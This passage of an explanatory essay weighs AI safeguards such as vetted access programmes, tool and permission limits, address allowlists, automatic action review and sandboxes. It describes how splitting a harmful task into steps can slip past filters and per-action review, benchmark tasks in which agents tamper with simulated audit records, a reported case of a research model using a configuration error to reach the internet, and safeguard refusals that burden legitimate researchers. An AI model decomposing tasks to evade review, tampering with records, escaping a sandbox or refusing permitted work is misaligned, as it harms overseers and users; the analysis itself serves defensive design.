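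The stronger biology model, GPT-Rosalind, was at first open only to qualified enterprises in the United States. Since September 11, 2026, eligible organisations anywhere can apply (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). A third programme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The description acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. An independent scientist or small clinic that can't meet the conditions has to use the ordinary model, with its refusals.

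### Limits on tools

A provider can also restrict what an agent is able to do, whoever is asking. Suppose the detective novel chatbot uses a tool to search the book. If the tool covers only the opening chapters, the chatbot doesn't have the murderer's name, so escalation fails. The reader who splits his question can still succeed, because all the facts he needs are in those chapters. To stop him, the publisher would have to remove facts that other readers also ask about.

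Narrower permissions should work better when the harm comes from an action the agent takes. Many of the tasks in DecompBench end with an agent tampering with a simulated company's audit records, using access it already has. An agent that could read those records but not change them would fail at these tasks however well someone split them, and the company wouldn't need to know who was behind the requests. But employees whose job includes correcting the records would have to make the changes themselves or ask for approval.

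OpenAI combines such limits with vetting. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber can reach the model only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen password alone does not give access. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* reports that the company also encourages Daybreak users of Codex, its coding agent, to use an automatic review of actions that need elevated permissions. If that review judges each action alone, a task split into steps could still pass, for the same reasons that split requests can pass a filter.

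A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run programs without reaching other systems. It limits damage only as long as the agent stays isolated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A sandbox also prevents legitimate work that requires access to outside systems, such as testing a client's live website.

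None of these limits would stop the attacker in Sun and colleagues' study, who assembles the pieces of program code on his own computer.
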